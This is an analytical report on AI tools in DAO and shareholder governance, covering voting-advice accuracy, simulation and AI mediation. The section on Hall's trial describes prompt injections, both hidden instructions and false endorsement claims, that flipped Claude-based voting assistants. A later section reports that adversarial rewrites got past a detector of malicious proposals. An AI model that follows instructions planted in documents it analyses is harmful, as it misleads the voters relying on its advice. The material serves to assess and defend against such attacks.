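The informative cases are the roughly 250 proposals on which DAO-AI disagreed with the result. If prices tended to fall after a DAO ignored its advice, that would be some evidence that the advice was good, but nobody can observe what would have happened if the DAO had followed it. Token prices also move for many reasons over a few days, and a good decision about security or long-term funding may not affect the price that week. Capponi and colleagues describe their paper as a preliminary exploration and plan to study causal effects in future work.

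### A stricter model at PowerDAO

Jansen and Verdot tested three OpenAI models on 102 decisions that PowerDAO made between December 2023 and September 2025. They had each model rate "yes" and "no" from 0 to 100 on a fixed list of criteria, such as feasibility or financial return, instead of asking for a verdict directly. Their program multiplies each rating by the criterion's weight and adds up the results, and the option with the higher total wins. Members can then see which criteria determined the result and dispute the weights.

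The model reported as GPT-4-mini agreed with PowerDAO on 66.7% of decisions, GPT-5-mini on 54.9% and GPT-5 on 52%. PowerDAO accepted 70 of the 102 proposals, so always answering yes would have matched 68.6% of its decisions, more than any of the three models did.

The newer models scored lower because they were stricter. GPT-5 recommended only 27 proposals. It opposed 29 of the 32 that PowerDAO rejected, but also 46 of the 70 that the DAO accepted. GPT-4-mini opposed only 12 of the 32. Jansen and Verdot argue that strictness may be worthwhile where a bad approval does more harm than a missed opportunity. They assign a penalty of 10 to each proposal that a model accepts and the DAO rejected, and a penalty of 1 to the opposite error. GPT-5 then has the lowest total of the models, 76, against 214 for GPT-4-mini, but rejecting every proposal would give a total of only 70.

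A fairer measure averages each model's success rates on the proposals that the DAO accepted and those it rejected, giving both groups equal weight. GPT-4-mini scores about 59%, GPT-5-mini 60% and GPT-5 62%, while any rule that always gives the same answer scores 50%. So the models could distinguish between the two groups to some extent. The newest did so slightly better, although its overall agreement was the lowest, but the sample is too small to be sure of the order.

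Readers also can't judge how impressive the 97% match with past results at KlimaDAO is without knowing how many of the 65 proposals passed and the match rate for those that failed.

### Advice on shareholder votes

Shareholders have a similar problem to DAO members, and researchers have studied it for longer. Large investors may have to vote at thousands of company meetings a year, and many buy recommendations from proxy advisers, mostly Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. Evidence from this field on AI advice is useful for DAOs, but company ballots are more standardised and come with more reliable information.

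*Beyond Bias* (Lee and Souther, 2026) tested Llama 3.3, a Meta model that anyone can download, on shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021. For each one, the model received the proposal, the sponsor's supporting statement, the board's objections and the guideline ISS had published for proposals of that type. It had to answer "For" or "Against" without giving reasons. It matched ISS's recommendation on 75% of 4,566 proposals.

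ISS had recommended "For" on 3,668 of them, so always answering "For" would have matched 80.3%. The model matched 85% of ISS's recommendations in favour but only a third of those against. Using Glass Lewis's guidelines on a smaller sample, it matched 64.4% of that firm's recommendations, more than the 60% that always answering "For" would have matched.

The model may differ from ISS without being wrong, because ISS does not always follow its own rules. When its guidelines called for supporting a proposal without exceptions, ISS did so only 77% of the time. Its rules have also become vaguer. Among the guidelines that applied to these proposals, the share calling for a case-by-case decision rose from about 15% in 2010 to about 45% in 2021. The model generally agreed with ISS less often on proposals covered by case-by-case guidelines.

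Lee and Souther therefore also looked at how shareholders voted. Proposals that ISS supported received an average of 40.2% of votes when the model also supported them and 33.9% when it opposed them. The same pattern held among proposals that ISS opposed. After adjusting for the company, the year and the type of proposal, a "For" recommendation from the model was associated with about 1.3 percentage points more support, compared with nearly 20 for one from ISS. The model apparently detected something that shareholders cared about and ISS missed, but the effect was small.

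Disagreements may also help identify votes to ask about. The model supported a proposal that ISS opposed in 19.9% of cases where the company had disclosed hiring a governance consultant, and in 12.3% of other cases. Lee and Souther do not claim that the consultants influenced ISS, because companies that hire them may differ in other ways. Still, a DAO could use the method by giving a model a delegate's published voting principles and asking the delegate about votes that seem to depart from them.

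The study deals with memory more thoroughly than *DAO-AI* does. Lee and Souther instructed the model to use only information from before the company's filing date, but a model may not be able to separate what it learned by date. They therefore repeated the test with the names of all organisations removed, and the results were similar. The model is also unlikely to have seen many of ISS's recommendations in training, because ISS keeps most of them behind a paywall, while DAO results are not paywalled.

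Changes to the instructions had moderate effects. Telling the model to follow the guideline strictly raised agreement to 76.4%, and telling it to act as a fund manager instead of a proxy adviser's analyst lowered it to 72.2%. Changing the model had a much larger effect. Without guidelines, Alibaba's Qwen3 matched ISS only 31.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% for Llama on the same task. With guidelines, Qwen3 reached 66.3%. An operator who picks a model without testing it may therefore also be choosing a pattern of votes, especially if the instructions leave the criteria open.

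### When the same question gets different answers

Lee and Souther set Llama to always choose the most probable next word, which makes it give the same answer to the same input every time. Public chatbots usually pick words with some randomness, and many also search the web, so their answers can vary.

For *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, Estin, Capuano and Fallati asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity how to vote in contested board elections held between 2023 and 2025. They asked the chatbots the same questions at different times and from different places. In 38% of the contests, the same chatbot's recommendation changed at least once. All three work at Kekst CNC, which advises companies on communications and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

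This does not mean that 38% of the answers were unreliable, because repeating a question makes it more likely that at least one answer will differ. A chatbot that gives its less common answer a tenth of the time has a 41% chance of changing its advice at least once in five attempts. But a shareholder who asks once cannot know whether she got the usual answer. In a DAO, two members with the same goals could ask the same assistant about the same proposal and receive opposite advice.

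The chatbots also all supported management less often than ISS did. On average they supported it in 37% of contests, ranging from 23% for Gemini to 41% for Perplexity, compared with 56% for ISS. Management won 59% of the contests. If many small investors moved from ISS to chatbots, dissident shareholders would probably gain without anyone having intended it.

The chatbots also relied on the advisers they might replace. More than half of their answers cited a recommendation from ISS or Glass Lewis as a deciding factor. An AI assistant in a DAO could similarly repeat the view of a prominent delegate whose comments it found on the forum. Members who consulted both the assistant and the delegate would then mistake one opinion for two independent ones.

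### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management business moved to stop using proxy advisers for its American votes (Hinks, 2026, *JPMorgan ditches proxy advisers in the US*, citing Reuters). It replaced them with its own AI system, Proxy IQ. According to Winston & Strawn's *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* (2026), the system collects and analyses data from 3,000 annual meetings, starting with the 2026 season.

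Proxy IQ is the most prominent case of a large investor relying on AI for voting advice, but it provides little evidence about how well such advice works. The published descriptions include no error rate and leave unclear how much the software decides and how much JPMorgan's staff do. A bank that builds its own system at least chooses the criteria itself. Fortune (2026) argued that JPMorgan may be becoming a new gatekeeper in place of those it criticised.

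The established proxy advisers are still active. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that ISS's recommendations were still associated with sharp differences in voting results in the first half of the year. *Staying Alive*, a review of the same season from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, mentions an AI voting tool at Wells Fargo but advises companies to keep paying close attention to ISS.

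### Hall's trial

After JPMorgan's move, the political scientist Andrew Hall built two voting assistants and tried to mislead them. He describes the results in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*.

For the first, he used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and gave it a statement of his views on how companies should behave. He asked it about a shareholder proposal for Microsoft to report on human rights risks from its AI products. The model advised him to vote no, for reasons he recognised as his own. He then added text to the proposal that the model could read but people could not see. The text claimed that large investors and both main proxy advisers supported the proposal, and told the model to recommend voting for it. The model changed its advice to yes.

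This is a prompt injection, which is text placed in a document to make an AI reading it follow the instructions of the text's author instead of the user's. It works because nothing in the model's input firmly separates the operator's instructions from the document. The operator can label the document as material to analyse, but the model may still treat a sentence inside it as a command.

The second assistant, based on Claude Sonnet 4, had instructions that set out ISS's principles. Hall tested it on 35 real shareholder proposals, and with the right instructions it agreed with ISS on more than 90% of them. Small changes to their wording, such as emphasising long-term shareholder value instead of accountability to stakeholders, noticeably shifted the agreement rate, though Hall does not say by how much.

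This assistant was harder to mislead than one without ISS's principles, but Hall misled it in one case. Like ISS, it at first opposed a proposal for Disney to report on its diversity programmes. Hall then added a visible section that presented the subject as a priority for institutional investors and claimed that major asset managers had backed it. The assistant switched to supporting the proposal, although the report Disney would have to write was the same.

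The trial is small and informal. With 35 proposals, a true agreement rate from about 78% to 97% would fit the result. Hall also seems to have adjusted the instructions while looking at the same proposals, which tends to inflate the score. ISS also supports most shareholder proposals, which makes agreement easier to reach. The reversals show that such manipulation can succeed, but not how often it does.

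In Hall's experience, recent models often detect hidden text, recognise it as an attack and warn the user, whereas earlier models were far more vulnerable. Recent models still sometimes fail, as Opus 4.5 did in his trial. This is one user's impression from 2026, not a measured rate, so a DAO should not assume that a newer model is immune to these attacks.

### Proposals written for AI readers

Hidden text is the easier problem because ordinary software can remove invisible characters before the model reads a proposal. A visible false claim is harder to handle because it looks like any other argument. Hall recommends detailed instructions that tell the model to focus on what a proposal would require, not on claims about who supports it. An operator could also have the assistant ignore any endorsement it cannot trace to the endorser's own statement.

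No one has run an equivalent trial on a working DAO assistant, but DAOs look more exposed than companies in some respects. Hall points out that his extra section would look out of place in a shareholder proposal, which follows a regular format. DAO proposals are mostly free text, so a section headed "evaluation framework" would not stand out. If the assistant also reads the forum, an attacker doesn't need to write the proposal, because anyone can post there. DAO-AI is instructed to count positive and negative comments, so a few dozen positive posts from new accounts could alter the model's input without any hidden text or false statement.

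Proposers can also tailor honest text to AI readers. Estin and colleagues found that press releases made up nearly a third of the sources that chatbots cited on board elections, while leading news media made up only 6%. The long slide presentations that companies prepare for human advisers hardly appeared. Estin and colleagues also ask whether companies should issue more releases during a contest to "flood the zone". Hall expects campaigns to go further and test different wordings on the major models before they publish.

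A DAO proposer could do this with little effort. If most members use the same public chatbot, she can run her draft through it as often as she likes and keep the version that gets the most favorable response. Publishing an assistant's exact instructions would let members check what goal it serves, but it would also let her test her drafts against those instructions. Keeping them secret would protect the assistant a little, but members would then have to trust the operator. An operator can reduce the problem by rewording the proposal neutrally, checking whether the recommendation changes, and telling voters if it does.

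## Simulating what a proposal would do

Advice on a proposal depends on what will happen if it passes, and simulation can partly predict that. Developers run a proposal's payload on a copy of the blockchain to see which balances and settings change. Risk analysts model how borrowers and traders might respond to a new setting as prices move. Some researchers also want to use language models as stand-ins for voters to predict how a community will react.

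Only the stand-in voters require AI. Payload simulation uses ordinary software, and the "agents" in risk models are mostly short programmed rules, although the firms that build the models also use machine learning.

### Running the payload on a copy of the blockchain

A blockchain's records are public, so anyone can copy them to a private computer and run transactions there without affecting the original. Simulation software needs the proposal's payload, the state of the blockchain at a chosen moment and the governance contract's rules. It produces a trace, which lists the calls the payload makes and the resulting changes.

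The main difficulty is that the contract won't execute a proposal that has not passed. *Mind the Gap* solves this by simulating the vote as well. Its software searches the DAO's past transactions to find who has voted and how long each stage lasts. It copies the blockchain as it stood just after the proposer submitted the proposal, casts "yes" votes from past voters' addresses, moves the clock past the voting period and any time lock, and executes the payload. Because the copy is private, the software can act for any address without the owner's key.

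The researchers tried this on 10,190 executed proposals from 358 DAOs on Ethereum and obtained a trace for 9,098 of them (89.3%). The others failed because the copied blockchain rejected a transaction, outside price data was missing, or the DAO had unusual voting rules.

Simpler tools have existed for years. Uniswap (2022) announced Seatbelt, a program that looks for new proposals every hour, runs a series of checks and publishes a report. BGD, a firm that worked on the software of the lending protocol Aave, adapted it for Aave's votes. Tally added Seatbelt for Uniswap and warned that basic simulations can miss problems with time locks, so a proposal may work in the test and fail after the vote. Voters also need to know who ran the simulation. *Mind the Gap* points out that proposers supplied the simulated results on Tally's site, so voters could not be sure they came from the real payload.

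A trace is exact but hard to read, and a language model can help by comparing it with the proposal's description. In a test on 144 proposals, GPT-4o caught 46.6% of the mismatches when asked only whether the code did anything malicious or undisclosed. It caught 83% when it had to find a passage in the description that justified each action. With a further rule that the passage must give an address, an amount or a named operation for risky actions, it caught every mismatch, but about a fifth of its warnings were false.

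On a larger set of 3,864 proposals, the full system caught 98.3% of mismatches, and 18% of its warnings were false. It would therefore flag a little over a quarter of proposals, which is manageable for human reviewers. The stricter questions were still needed with a newer model. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, caught only 35.1% of mismatches when the researchers asked the simple question. When another model rewrote malicious descriptions to get past the system, about 20% of the attempts succeeded, rising to about 30% when that model had the system's exact instructions.

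The trace only shows what the proposal would do to the blockchain as it was when copied. If a payload sells tokens at the market price, for example, the DAO may receive a different amount from the one in the trace. The trace also can't show whether a change is wise. BGD gives the example of an 800% interest rate, which might be an error for DAI, a token meant to be worth one dollar, but intended for AMPL, a token with a very different design.

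### Collateral, liquidation and bad debt

To judge a change in a lending protocol's settings, voters need to know how people will respond to it. Borrowers deposit collateral, such as ether, worth more than they borrow. If the collateral loses too much value, anyone may repay some of the debt and take collateral worth the same amount plus a bonus, which is called liquidation. The bonus gives outsiders a reason to act while the collateral still covers the loan. If they act too late, the shortfall becomes bad debt, and depositors or the DAO bear the loss.

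Suppose two borrowers each deposit $100 of ether. One owes $79 and the other $84, both in dollar-priced tokens, and the liquidation bonus is 5%. To repay a borrower's whole debt, liquidators must be able to take collateral worth 1.05 times that debt.

| | Debt of $79 | Debt of $84 |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral needed | $82.95 | $88.20 |
| Left over if ether falls 10% (collateral worth $90) | $7.05 | $1.80 |
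| Left over if ether falls 15% (collateral worth $85) | $2.05 | −$3.20 |

If the price falls 10% before liquidators act, both loans are covered. If it falls 15%, the second loan's collateral is $3.20 short. Liquidators could then repay only about $80.95 of the $84 debt before the collateral ran out, leaving $3.05 of bad debt. In general, a loan is covered if the price falls by no more than 1 − 1.05 × debt ÷ collateral, which is about 17% for the first loan and 11.8% for the second.

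An analyst who assumes a 10% fall will therefore call both loans safe, and one who assumes 15% will not, even though they agree on every fact about the loans. Voters who read only the conclusion can't tell how much it depends on the assumption.

Estimated losses can depend heavily on how far prices are assumed to fall. The Aave service providers' *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) estimates the bad debt that a fall in ether would cause among loans in other currencies. For Aave's main market on Ethereum, the estimate is $169,000 if ether falls 20%, $2.86 million if it falls 30%, and $100.82 million if it falls 50%. The estimate for a 50% fall is almost 600 times the estimate for a 20% fall.

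The example also assumes that someone will promptly liquidate the whole loan. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) found that at least 59.1% of liquidation opportunities at Aave would have been unprofitable if each liquidation had cost $100. Aave and Compound also limited each liquidation to half the loan, which can leave the remaining debt larger than its collateral. After a 15% fall, the loan in the example has $85 of collateral for $84 of debt. If a liquidator repays $42 of the debt, she takes $44.10 of collateral and leaves $40.90 to cover the other $42.

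*Toxic Liquidation Spirals* (2022) studies this effect, which begins once debt exceeds about 95% of the collateral when the liquidation bonus is 5%. The paper examines an episode in November 2022 that left Aave with $1.78 million of bad debt.

### How Gauntlet and Chaos Labs model risk

The firms Gauntlet and Chaos Labs advise lending protocols on settings such as how much people can borrow against each asset. Both use agent-based simulation, which gives simulated people simple rules and records what happens when they interact.

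The software takes the existing loans, the proposed setting, and data on how prices move and how much buyers will pay. It generates a path of prices for each asset. As prices change, simulated borrowers adjust their loans, and simulated liquidators close loans when the bonus exceeds their costs. The liquidators then sell the collateral, which can lower its price further and trigger more liquidations. The software repeats this with many price paths to produce a range of possible losses for each setting.

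The analyst still has to decide how much risk is worth taking. Gauntlet looks for settings that reduce expected bad debt and liquidations while increasing borrowing, which brings the protocol revenue. In its models, the firm favours more borrowing as long as risk does not rise significantly relative to the protocol's reserves. A setting that is optimal by this standard may not suit a cautious depositor.

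Gauntlet can also simulate a chosen fall in the price of ether, so a DAO can request results under several assumptions. New assets are harder to model because the firm usually needs about 30 days of market data before it can simulate one, according to Gauntlet's *Frequently asked questions*. The method therefore offers little help to a DAO deciding whether to accept a newly issued token as collateral.

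Chaos Labs ran its simulations for Aave on its proprietary platform, so outsiders could read about the method but not repeat the calculations in full. Aave's DAO paid for the work. According to Chaos Labs, the budget was $3 million in 2025, about 2% of Aave's revenue. The firm resigned in spring 2026, saying it had been losing money on the contract and disagreed with how Aave wanted to manage risk. Aave Labs, the company that develops the protocol, had supported a $5 million budget, but Chaos Labs estimated that it needed at least $8 million. Aave's founder replied that Chaos Labs had also asked to become the sole risk provider, which he did not want.

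Risk analysts paid by the DAO have a reason to do good work, because a large loss would damage their reputation, but they may also hesitate to recommend settings that reduce the DAO's revenue. These incentives are not evidence of whether their forecasts are accurate.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Gauntlet has published one such comparison, between two versions of its model and actual daily losses at Aave over two weeks. Both versions estimated value at risk, the loss in an unusually bad case. The old version's estimate was nearly $1 million, and the new version's was about $10,000. Gauntlet reports that actual losses never exceeded $1,000 a day and considers the new estimate more realistic.

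Two quiet weeks are a weak test of a model of losses on bad days. If losses exceed a correct estimate on one day in twenty, there is still about a 49% chance (0.95^14) of no such day in two weeks. The smaller estimate was closer to what happened, but this doesn't show that it would be accurate in a crash.

Better tests are difficult because there have been few crashes to study. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) notes that these protocols rarely have more than five years of history and that the available data tend to leave out lending pools that failed. *Measuring DeFi Risk* (2026) provides some independent evidence, using its own measure of risk and finding that liquidations on Aave and Compound generally increased with it. This suggests that public data can reveal when a protocol is fragile, but it does not test Gauntlet's or Chaos Labs' models, and liquidations often cause no bad debt.

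Chaos Labs claims "zero material bad debt" at Aave since November 2022, during which time the protocol processed more than $2 billion in liquidations. That is a good record, though the firm reported it itself. Aave's $1.78 million loss dates from the same month, so the claim depends on when the firm started or what it counts as material. Readers also can't tell from the record whether the settings were well judged or merely cautious, because either would have prevented losses.

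### Letting software change the settings

Aave also let software apply some of the recommended changes. The DAO votes once to set limits, and the software can then make changes within them without a new vote, through a contract called a Risk Steward. Chaos Labs said its system was making hundreds of changes a month across more than 250 markets. The published accounts describe formulas and limits, not language models.

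In 2025, members approved Aave DAO's *[ARFC] Automation of the Slope2 Parameter via Risk Oracles*, which concerned interest rates. Aave's rates depend on utilisation, the share of deposits that borrowers have taken. When utilisation is too high, depositors cannot withdraw, so above a threshold the rate rises steeply to make borrowers repay:

rate = base rate + slope1 + slope2 × (utilisation − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

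Slope2 sets how steep the rise is. For WETH, a form of ether that lending contracts can handle, it had been fixed at 20%. Chaos Labs' software started Slope2 at 8% and was supposed to raise it gradually while utilisation stayed above the threshold.

*Retro* (2026) by LlamaRisk, another risk firm that Aave's DAO pays, describes the first serious test. Utilisation passed the 92% threshold on 6 February 2026. Six hours later, with utilisation above 95%, the system cut slope2 to 6.5% and did not raise it again for 14 hours. During a second spike, on 15 February, utilisation reached 99.85% while slope2 was 6.73%. The highest rate borrowers could face was 9.18%, compared with 22.45% under the old fixed setting. Slope2 stayed below 8%, which LlamaRisk understood to be its minimum, for 125 hours in a row.

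Chaos Labs replied in the same thread that 8% was a starting value, not an enforced minimum. It said the first cut was deliberate, because ether was earning less elsewhere and a sudden increase in rates could have forced borrowers into a disorderly exit. The earlier announcement that slope2 would start at "its minimum value in each market" supports LlamaRisk on the minimum. It is less clear whether the lower rates were a mistake, because the episode caused no bad debt but nobody can observe what higher rates would have done. The episode shows that people were still making decisions behind a system that the DAO had approved as automatic.

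A clearer failure followed on 10 March, involving wstETH, a token that represents ether earning interest and slowly rises in value against ether. To stop attackers from inflating its price, Aave caps how fast that value can rise. It calculates the cap from a past exchange rate plus an allowance for growth since then.

*Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs' account of the incident, explains that the software tried to raise the starting rate from about 1.1572 to 1.2282, its value a week earlier. The contract limited each increase to 3%, so the rate rose only to 1.1919. The software nevertheless set the date to a week earlier, as if the full increase had gone through. This produced a cap of about 1.1939, and Aave began to value wstETH 2.85% below its real exchange rate.

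Borrowers close to their limits lost collateral although the market had not moved. Liquidators closed loans involving 10,938 wstETH, worth about $26 million, in 34 accounts. Aave suffered no bad debt, but liquidators gained about 499 ETH, of which Aave had recovered 141 when the report was published. The DAO's treasury was to cover the rest of the borrowers' compensation. LlamaRisk later put the borrowers' losses at about $1.03 million and counted 47 wrongful liquidations, which may be consistent with the 34 accounts because one account can be liquidated several times.

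LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026) states that this was the first update from a newly deployed system and that a test on a copy of the blockchain would have caught the error. The test would only have needed to check whether the new cap was below the current exchange rate. In its *Post-Mortem* response, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility and promised to add that check. It explained that nobody had updated the starting rate for over a year, which put the case outside the scenarios it normally tested. A simple run of the actual transaction would have been more useful here than the firm's elaborate simulation system.

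Models that generate prices from past market movements can also miss losses that start outside the market, because they would not normally include events such as a bridge exploit. On 18 April 2026, an attacker exploited the bridge that moves rsETH, another token representing ether, between blockchains. The attacker obtained 116,500 rsETH without giving up any on the other side of the bridge, deposited 89,567 of them at Aave and borrowed about $193 million of other tokens against them.

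Aave's service providers then simulated the consequences for each affected borrower. They estimated bad debt of $123.7 million if all rsETH holders shared the loss, and $230.1 million if only holders on networks other than Ethereum bore it. Which estimate applied depended on a decision by Kelp, the issuer of rsETH, so more market data would not have settled the question. The estimates changed again after Arbitrum's Security Council froze 30,766 ETH held by the attacker, according to an update in the *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* thread.

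In May, Aave's DAO voted almost unanimously to renew LlamaRisk's contract and expand its role. The firm receives 3 million GHO, Aave's dollar-priced token, and 5,000 AAVE for the year. It promised new automated systems whose code outsiders can verify, which would address its main complaint about Chaos Labs. LlamaRisk had a commercial interest in making that complaint, because it was a competitor and took over much of the work. People still propose some changes directly. For example, TokenLogic (2026), in *[Risk Stewards] August 2026* recommended a lower slope1 for WETH on three networks.

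### Language models as stand-ins for voters

A simulated electorate would need a profile of each voter, including their token holdings, past votes and public comments. The operator gives a language model the proposal and one voter's profile at a time, and asks how that person would vote. Software then adds up the answers, weighted by token holdings, to predict the result. If the operator also asks for reasons, the output includes a list of likely objections.

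*Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) sets out a plan of this kind for Cardano, a blockchain whose token holders can delegate their votes to representatives. The simulation would include delegators, representatives and attackers. Some would vote by ideology, some by calculated self-interest, and some would adapt through methods such as language-model reasoning. Researchers could replay past votes with an approval threshold of 75% instead of 67%, or with turnout of 15%. The paper suggests this could isolate the effects of the rules, but that would work only if the simulated voters responded to new rules as real people do, which the plan does not test.

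Reproducing disagreement is harder than predicting the winner. Suppose 100 similar members each have a 60% chance of supporting a proposal. If the model gives each member's most likely answer, it will forecast 100 votes to none, which gets the likely winner right but misses about 40 opponents. Picking answers at random according to the model's probabilities would help, but only if those probabilities are accurate. Simulating more members would not correct an error in the probabilities, because every simulated member would share it.

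The 2025 tests of DAO-AI and of the models at PowerDAO do not settle whether language models can overcome this problem, because the systems produced one recommendation per proposal, not a forecast of how members would split. A proper test would compare the predicted split with the real one, using votes held after the model's training ended. The model's forecasts would also need to be more accurate than those from a simple rule, such as assuming that each delegate will vote as they usually do.

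Even a good model of ordinary members could predict the wrong result, because a few large holders often decide the vote. A simulation of the people who had commented on Compound's Proposal 289 would have covered the known opponents reasonably well, but it would have had no profiles for the addresses whose late votes passed the proposal.

### How a published forecast can change the vote

Seeing a forecast can change how people vote, which can cause the predicted result or prevent it. If the forecast predicts an easy win, supporters may not bother to vote, and the proposal could miss its quorum. Opponents may give up or look for help. Some delegates may vote with the side expected to win.

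In a token vote, one large holder can make any published forecast of the result wrong, even if the operator publishing it can predict her behaviour perfectly. Suppose that 55 tokens will vote for a proposal and 45 against it, whatever the forecast. Another holder has 20 tokens and opposes the proposal, but she votes only if she thinks her side will otherwise lose. If the operator forecasts that the proposal will pass, she votes, and it fails by 65 to 55. If the operator forecasts that it will fail, she doesn't vote, and it passes by 55 to 45.

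An operator who keeps the forecast private avoids this problem but gains an advantage over other members. For example, the operator could tell one side how many more votes it needs while the other side still expects to win. A DAO could instead publish the likely objections without the predicted tally. Members could then answer the objections before voting, though a long list from simulated people might still make a proposal look less popular than it is.

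## Helping stakeholders find agreement

Once members know the likely objections to a proposal, they can try to revise it so that more people accept it. In most DAOs, delegates and volunteers do this on the forum. AI can do some of this work, but each task it takes on can leave people out in a different way.

### From the first draft to the reminder

Suppose some members want to end a DAO's grants programme and others want to double its budget. Someone first has to work out whom the decision affects. An assistant can use the draft proposal, the payment records and the list of token holders to suggest groups to consult. It will probably miss people who keep their tokens on an exchange, because the blockchain shows only the exchange's address. It may also miss grant recipients and users who hold no tokens, although they could lose the most.

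The assistant reads the forum and chat channels and lists the distinct positions. The list leaves out the views of members who have not posted and anything said in private channels. Someone with several accounts can also look like several supporters (a Sybil attack).

Next, the assistant sorts the positions into groups. A member who sides with one group on the budget and another on timing may fit neither, so short descriptions of the groups will probably omit her view.

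A language model can use these groups and the original proposal to draft a compromise, such as keeping the programme but paying teams in stages as they deliver work. Vague wording makes agreement easier, but this compromise doesn't specify how much the teams will get. Whoever writes the payload will have to decide the amount, and may favour one side.

The draft then goes back to members. The assistant collects their comments and produces a new version with a list of changes. Others may count members who only had time for one round as supporters of a version they never read.

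Finally, before voting closes, the assistant sends reminders to members who have not voted. Members who have given no contact details will not get one. An operator could also steer the vote by reminding only one side.

### Grouping people by their answers

Polis is open-source software for finding points of agreement in large groups. Participants write short statements, and others agree, disagree or pass. The software puts the answers in a grid with a row for each person and a column for each statement. An entry might be 1 for "agree", −1 for "disagree" and 0 for "pass". Polis then groups people whose rows are similar.

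This takes statistics rather than a language model. The software cannot misread an argument, because it does not use the text of the statements. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a limitation, since the reasons behind people's answers may be what they need to find agreement.

In the grants example, 100 members might answer like this:

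| Statement | Larger group (70 people) | Smaller group (30 people) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the programme | 63 agree (90%) | 3 agree (10%) | 66 |
| Double the budget | 7 agree (10%) | 27 agree (90%) | 34 |
| Pay grants in stages | 42 agree (60%) | 21 agree (70%) | 63 |

Ending the programme has the most support overall, but nearly everyone in the smaller group opposes it. Only staged payments have a majority in both groups. Software can find such statements by multiplying the share of supporters in one group by the share in the other, so a statement that one group strongly opposes scores low even if the other strongly supports it. Staged payments score 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, while ending the programme scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Polis uses a version of this calculation.

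However, the binding vote counts tokens. Suppose the smaller group holds 60% of them, and each group's tokens are spread evenly among its members. If everyone votes, doubling the budget wins with 58% of the tokens, although only 34 people want it. Staged payments would get 66%, but the smaller group has little reason to accept them when it can win without compromising. A tool that counts people can therefore find a compromise that the large holders do not need.

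Fake accounts can also change the result. Someone might add 20 of them, with 19 supporting an end to the programme and one supporting staged payments. If the software treats these accounts as a third group, the score for staged payments falls to 0.021 and the score for ending the programme falls to about 0.086, which puts it ahead. The DAO could weight answers by tokens to prevent this, but its largest token holders would then control the exercise.

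### The Habermas Machine

*Habermolt* (2026), which proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, contrasts Polis with systems that write a single statement for the whole group. The best-known of these is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people would agree under ideal conditions of debate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the machine on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

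Participants usually worked in groups of five and spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Everyone wrote a short opinion in private. One language model used these opinions to draft candidate statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. Ordinary software then ran a simulated election with the predicted rankings, using a rule that stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote. Participants ranked the top statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to write revised statements, and the group voted again.

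Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups. One member of each group acted as mediator, with some training and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants endorsed them more strongly than the mediators' even after an adjustment for length. This lead over amateurs is modest, and the test did not include professional mediators.

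A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. The paper's summary also lists fairness as a quality that outside judges rated higher, but the detailed results show no significant difference in whether the statements summarised opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The criticism round was useful. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put effort into the revision, so Tessler and colleagues ran another test in which some revised statements ignored the criticisms. Participants ranked these below the statements that used the criticisms.

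### Whether people changed their minds

Tessler and colleagues also asked participants for their views before and after the discussions. They measured agreement as the difference between the shares of a group on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 percentage points. The score rose by about eight points on average. This is equivalent to one person switching to the majority side in one of every five five-person groups, since each such switch raises a group's score by 40 points. In the first set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants reported no change in their view in 60.3% of rounds.

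In a comparison test, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not increase. But they could not reply to or question each other, as DAO members do on a forum, so the test does not show that the machine works better than ordinary debate. The machine may not be essential, because an exploratory analysis found similar movement toward agreement in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. Tessler and colleagues suggest that this movement may come from the procedure, in which a mediator hears each person privately and then proposes a common text.

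A mediator that seeks broad approval could side with the majority. To check for this, the researchers converted each opinion and statement into numbers representing its position on the question. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticism round. People's own views still moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

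The last experiment was an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. They discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions, and agreement again increased. There was some evidence that the groups moved in the same direction on five of the questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. Most of the 5,734 participants across all the experiments were volunteers from an online research platform, although *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes them all as representative.

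### What would differ in a DAO

The participants in these experiments were not token holders and had no money at stake. The statements they approved were not binding, so they had little reason to exaggerate or hide their real aims. A DAO member who expects to lose a grant has reason to do both. Each participant also had equal weight in the election, whereas a DAO would have to decide whether to count people or tokens.

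The assembly also left out the usual fact-finding and expert testimony. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine looks for common ground among people who are already informed, and that informing them would take a separate system. The machine doesn't check facts, so if most participants believe something false, its statement may repeat it. With Compound's Proposal 289, for example, members first needed to know whether the DAO could get its money back. A balanced statement written without that information could have made a bad deal easier to accept.

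A DAO that uses an ordinary chatbot may not get results as good as the Habermas Machine's. That system used models adapted from DeepMind's Chinchilla and trained on people's ratings and rankings. In a side test, it did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer and larger model that had only been given instructions for the task. Both models are now old, and a current one might need less special training.

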